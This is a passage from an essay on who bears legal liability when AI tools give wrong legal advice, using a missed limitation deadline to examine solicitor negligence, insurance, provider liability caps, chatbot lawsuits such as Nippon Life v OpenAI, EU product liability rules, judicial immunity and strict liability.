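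However, courts don't have to accept whatever a profession does. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), the Privy Council held Hong Kong solicitors negligent for following a common way of completing property sales, because it exposed clients to an obvious risk they could easily have avoided. That reasoning applies more readily to a lawyer who fails to look up a limitation period, which is easy, than to one who doesn't repeat two hours of research.

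It is unclear how accurate a tool must be before a solicitor may rely on it. Vos (2024), in *Damned if you do and damned if you don’t*, asks how a court could decide that using a tool that is 99 per cent accurate is careful but using one that is 95 per cent accurate isn't. Flenley (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and lawyers’ negligence*, asks whether courts should judge AI-produced legal work by the standard of a competent human solicitor at all. Courts seem strict for now. According to Gatehouse Law's *The ghost in the machine*, the court in *Cork v Smith* (2026) said lawyers can't outsource legal research or reasoning to an AI.

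### The firm's insurer and the tool's provider

English solicitors must carry professional indemnity insurance, and the SRA's minimum terms let insurers refuse to pay for only a few reasons. The buyer will therefore probably get his £28,000 even if the firm is short of money. But insurance weakens the firm's reason to check. If the firm pays the first £5,000 of each claim, the insurer pays the other £23,000, which affects the firm only through higher premiums.

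An insurer could restore some of the incentive to check by charging more to firms that don't. Law360 UK's *Architects Face Liability Risks Over AI Design Reliance* reports that AI is already changing how insurers judge the risk of covering architects. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, expect insurers to ask how firms use AI and what checks they have. A law firm could answer these questions with the audit trail that Vos wants lawyers to keep of their checks. That trail might show that a solicitor opened the statute, but it wouldn't show whether she understood it.

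Insurers also have reason to worry about unchecked AI work because claims may arrive together if 500 solicitors all rely on a tool that miscounts dates. When solicitors make their own separate mistakes, the claims are spread over the years and an insurer can predict roughly how many it will get. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for policies that included professional liability. If a firm has such a policy, a client who wins a claim against it over an AI error might not get paid.

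The firm could try to recover its loss from the tool's provider, but software contracts commonly cap the provider's liability at about a year's fees. Under such a cap, a firm that pays £6,000 a year would get back at most about £6,000, and only if it proved that the provider had broken the contract. If the contract requires lawyers to check all output, the provider will also blame the solicitor for not checking. The provider may be unable to recover its own loss from the company whose language model it uses, a position A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle".

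*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, criticised how easily large developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. In the case of the wrong date, it isn't obvious who that is, because the provider can correct the tool once for every user, but the solicitor needed only ten minutes to check her client's deadline.

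### Liability for not using AI

Lawyers can also be liable for failing to use AI. Vos had been predicting this since at least March 2024, according to Hughes-Williams and Brain. The Taskforce's test is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used AI in the same situation. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers risk being sued for failing to use AI* (2026) gives its examples:

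- a solicitor who doesn't advise a client in the Business and Property Courts that an AI tool could review a large volume of documents
- a radiologist who doesn't use an accurate, cost-effective tool for finding tumours
- an auditor who doesn't use AI to look for anomalies in more transactions than people could review by hand

Suppose a client's case involves 100,000 documents. At 50 documents an hour, reading them all takes 2,000 hours and costs £400,000. If a suitable tool and a proper check of a sample would have cost £50,000, but the solicitor never mentioned this option, the client could claim that he lost £350,000 as a result. He would have to show that a competent solicitor would have mentioned the option and that he would have chosen it.

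A solicitor who doesn't use an AI tool may be negligent, which makes it harder to follow Yuvaraj's advice to give up a tool that costs too much to check. She may also be negligent if she uses the tool without enough oversight. She can avoid both risks by using it and checking properly, but her client may refuse to pay for the check. Her best option may be to explain the choice to the client and agree in writing how much checking the fee covers. The contract could also name the tool or set a minimum accuracy.

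For now this pressure is limited. Cripps' *When is it negligent for a professional to use or ignore AI* argues that a professional is unlikely to be negligent merely for not using an available AI tool. A solicitor who reads the limitation statute herself runs little risk of being found negligent for not asking a chatbot. A&O Shearman also suggest that choosing between suitable tools should normally be a matter of professional judgement.

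The pressure to use AI will probably grow as more lawyers adopt it, because the test for negligence depends partly on what competent lawyers do. If enough of them adopt a tool to save time, those who don't might have to justify their choice, even if nobody has shown that the tool gives clients better results. Liability would then push lawyers towards AI tools before checking them became affordable.

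### The buyer asked a chatbot himself

If the buyer got the wrong date from ChatGPT, he has no solicitor to sue. He would have to sue OpenAI, and under English law he would probably lose. Negligence law rarely compensates people for purely financial loss unless the defendant took responsibility for the advice. The Taskforce thought a court was unlikely to treat a chatbot's statements as the developer's own, especially if the developer warns that nobody reviews them. The developer could still be liable for making misleading claims about the chatbot's accuracy or testing.

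OpenAI's standard terms are another obstacle for him. For users outside Europe, they have capped its liability at $100 or what the user paid in the past year, whichever is greater. British consumer law limits such terms, but the buyer would still need to show that OpenAI had broken a duty to him. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests an argument that might help him: if a provider markets its chatbot as an "intelligent assistant", its duty might cover the sort of information a human secretary would give. Warnings and contract terms alone wouldn't then settle whether the provider was liable.

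In October 2025 OpenAI banned the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice and drafting court documents (The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026)). The wording quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation* prohibits this only without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The ban does little for the buyer if ChatGPT answers his question anyway, and it lets OpenAI argue that he shouldn't have asked.

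He would have a much stronger claim if the same wrong date came from a chatbot on a claims company's website. The Taskforce expects a business to be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf, and a Canadian tribunal has held an airline liable for what its chatbot told a passenger. The developer of a specialised app for legal deadlines might also owe him a duty if it should have known that mistakes were likely, hard to notice and harmful. So his claim is weakest when the date comes from a general chatbot, even though many people use one for legal problems.

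The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot's legal advice came from the user's opponent, Nippon Life's American subsidiary. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim against the company in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. She turned to ChatGPT, which allegedly produced an argument that the lawyer had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, according to the National Law Review. A court refused to reopen the case, but she then filed dozens of motions that Nippon Life calls meritless.

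Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 for practising law without a licence. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop ChatGPT from giving individuals legal advice. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026)).

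Nippon Life's case against OpenAI was still pending in October. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, pointed out that month that Nippon Life could lose without the court deciding whether Illinois's 1917 law against corporations providing legal services applies to chatbots, because the company relied on an older law about unlicensed people.

A win for Nippon Life might not help people like the motorhome buyer either. The claim would compensate an opponent for the cost of fighting bad motions, not a user who followed bad advice. Practising law without a licence is unlawful even when the advice is right, so OpenAI could respond by making ChatGPT refuse legal questions instead of making its answers more accurate. A New York bill that was pending when Nippon Life sued would do more for users by letting them sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

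Users have a stronger basis for a claim when a chatbot's advice leads to physical injury. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. People who get bad legal advice mostly lose money or rights, and negligence law protects against those losses less readily than against physical injury.

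### What the EU's liability rules leave out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. English law has a similar rule, but it generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car. The Law Commission plans to review whether the rule should also cover software that isn't part of a physical product.

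The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the claimant used it only for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the claimant used the data for any professional purpose. A lost legal claim isn't on the list, and under the directive's recitals, pure economic loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. So even if the buyer lived in Dublin, he couldn't use the directive to recover his £40,000.

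A user who suffered a covered injury would have another difficulty, because the directive's recitals distinguish software from information, which is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a health column's incorrect advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's provider could similarly argue that a wrong answer is only information, and the user could reply that the software that generated it was defective. Vos expects that disputes over when a chatbot counts as a product will cause confusion.

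The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people bring negligence claims by letting courts order defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal.

The withdrawal makes little difference to the buyer, because he can easily prove that the wrong date caused his loss, and the proposal left national law to decide whether anyone owed him a duty. The withdrawal matters more to someone who can't find out why an AI produced a harmful recommendation. According to the Law Gazette, the Taskforce's report also acknowledged "liability gaps" in proving what caused a harm. The report suggested that English courts could draw conclusions against a defendant who hadn't kept records.

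### A judge relied on the date

Now suppose the buyer sues late and the dealer argues that the deadline has passed. The judge consults an AI tool, accepts the wrong deadline it gives and orders the dealer to pay £40,000. The dealer can't sue her, because English judges are immune from claims over their judicial decisions, even careless ones. It can't sue the government, because the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 bars claims over what judges do in their judicial role. The Human Rights Act allows damages for judicial mistakes made in good faith only in narrow cases involving detention.

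Without this immunity, losing parties could sue judges, so a judge might favour the side with more money for lawyers, and disputes might never end. The case for immunity is weaker when a judge signs a draft without reading it, because there is no independent judgement to protect. But a court could find this out only by questioning her about how she reached the decision, which would expose careful judges to the same questioning.

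The dealer can appeal, normally within 21 days. If it wins, the buyer must return the money, but the dealer may not recover all its legal costs. If it never notices the mistake, it has no remedy. The dealer probably couldn't recover its loss from the tool's provider either, since it has no contract with the provider and the loss is purely financial.

A party harmed by a court's unchecked AI answer might be able to sue its own barrister for failing to correct the judge, because English advocates lost their immunity in 2000. The barrister could then have to pay for the error without ever having used the tool.

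The CEPEJ recommends that the State remain liable for damage from court AI tools, which would close much of this gap. A government could pay compensation whenever an appeal court found that a judgment had relied on a tool's mistake, whether or not the judge had been careless. The courts would then have a financial reason to give judges more time to check the tools' answers. EU law already makes states pay for judicial errors, but only when a court of last resort manifestly breaches EU law.

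### The human nearest to the machine

The dealer's barrister became what Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies technology and society, calls a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, while the person nearest the failure protects the technology and its makers by taking the blame, even though they may have had little control. One of the paper's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced up, and pilots used to relying on automation suddenly had to fly by hand.

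A piece in Harvard's JOLT Digest makes a similar argument, calling the human overseer a "liability sponge" for faults in the whole system. That description fits some kinds of legal work better than others. The solicitor who passed on the wrong date isn't in a moral crumple zone, because she could have looked it up in ten minutes. A junior employee whose firm allows her five minutes to approve a 20-page advice is much closer to one, as is a judge with a week to approve 1,000 drafts. The judge has immunity, though, so she takes only the blame, while the parties bear the loss.

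One reply is to make the firm strictly liable, so it pays for every wrong answer whether or not anyone was careless. Suppose a firm gives 10,000 pieces of AI-drafted advice a year, 1 per cent are wrong, and each mistake costs the client £5,000. The firm would pay £500,000 a year. If a better tool cost £150,000 more and halved the errors, it would save the firm £250,000 in compensation, so the firm would buy it. Under negligence law, a firm that had taken reasonable care would owe nothing for the remaining mistakes and would have much less reason to pay for the better tool.

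English law already makes some institutions liable without fault. The Taskforce thought a hospital would probably be liable for harm from an AI diagnostic tool even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep the patient safe. The hospital could then try to recover its losses from the developer. Extending this approach to law firms would remove the need to find a careless individual. In Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain*, the Law Society's vice president said the law is still uncertain when AI causes harm without negligence.

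Under strict liability, the firm in the example would need to charge about £50 more for each piece of advice, which many clients would accept in return for guaranteed compensation. But firms might turn away difficult cases, where the tool is more likely to be wrong, and the people with those cases often need a lawyer most.

### Compensation without an explanation

Even strict liability doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the advice. If mistakes cost the firm an average of £50 per piece of advice and a full check costs £1,200, the firm saves money by skipping the checks and compensating the clients who lose out. It would then be fully liable for advice that perhaps nobody at the firm could explain.

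The motorhome buyer may not mind, because he wanted money from the dealer and gets roughly the same amount from the firm. But if a mother loses custody of her child after her lawyer misses a deadline, suing the lawyer won't restore custody. She may want to know why the lawyer thought there was more time, and a lawyer who never checked the date can only tell her that the tool supplied it.

Liability can make an honest explanation less likely, because insurers commonly forbid policyholders from admitting fault without permission and firms often settle claims on confidential terms. The mother could receive a cheque and a letter from a claims handler but never hear from anyone who had thought about her case.
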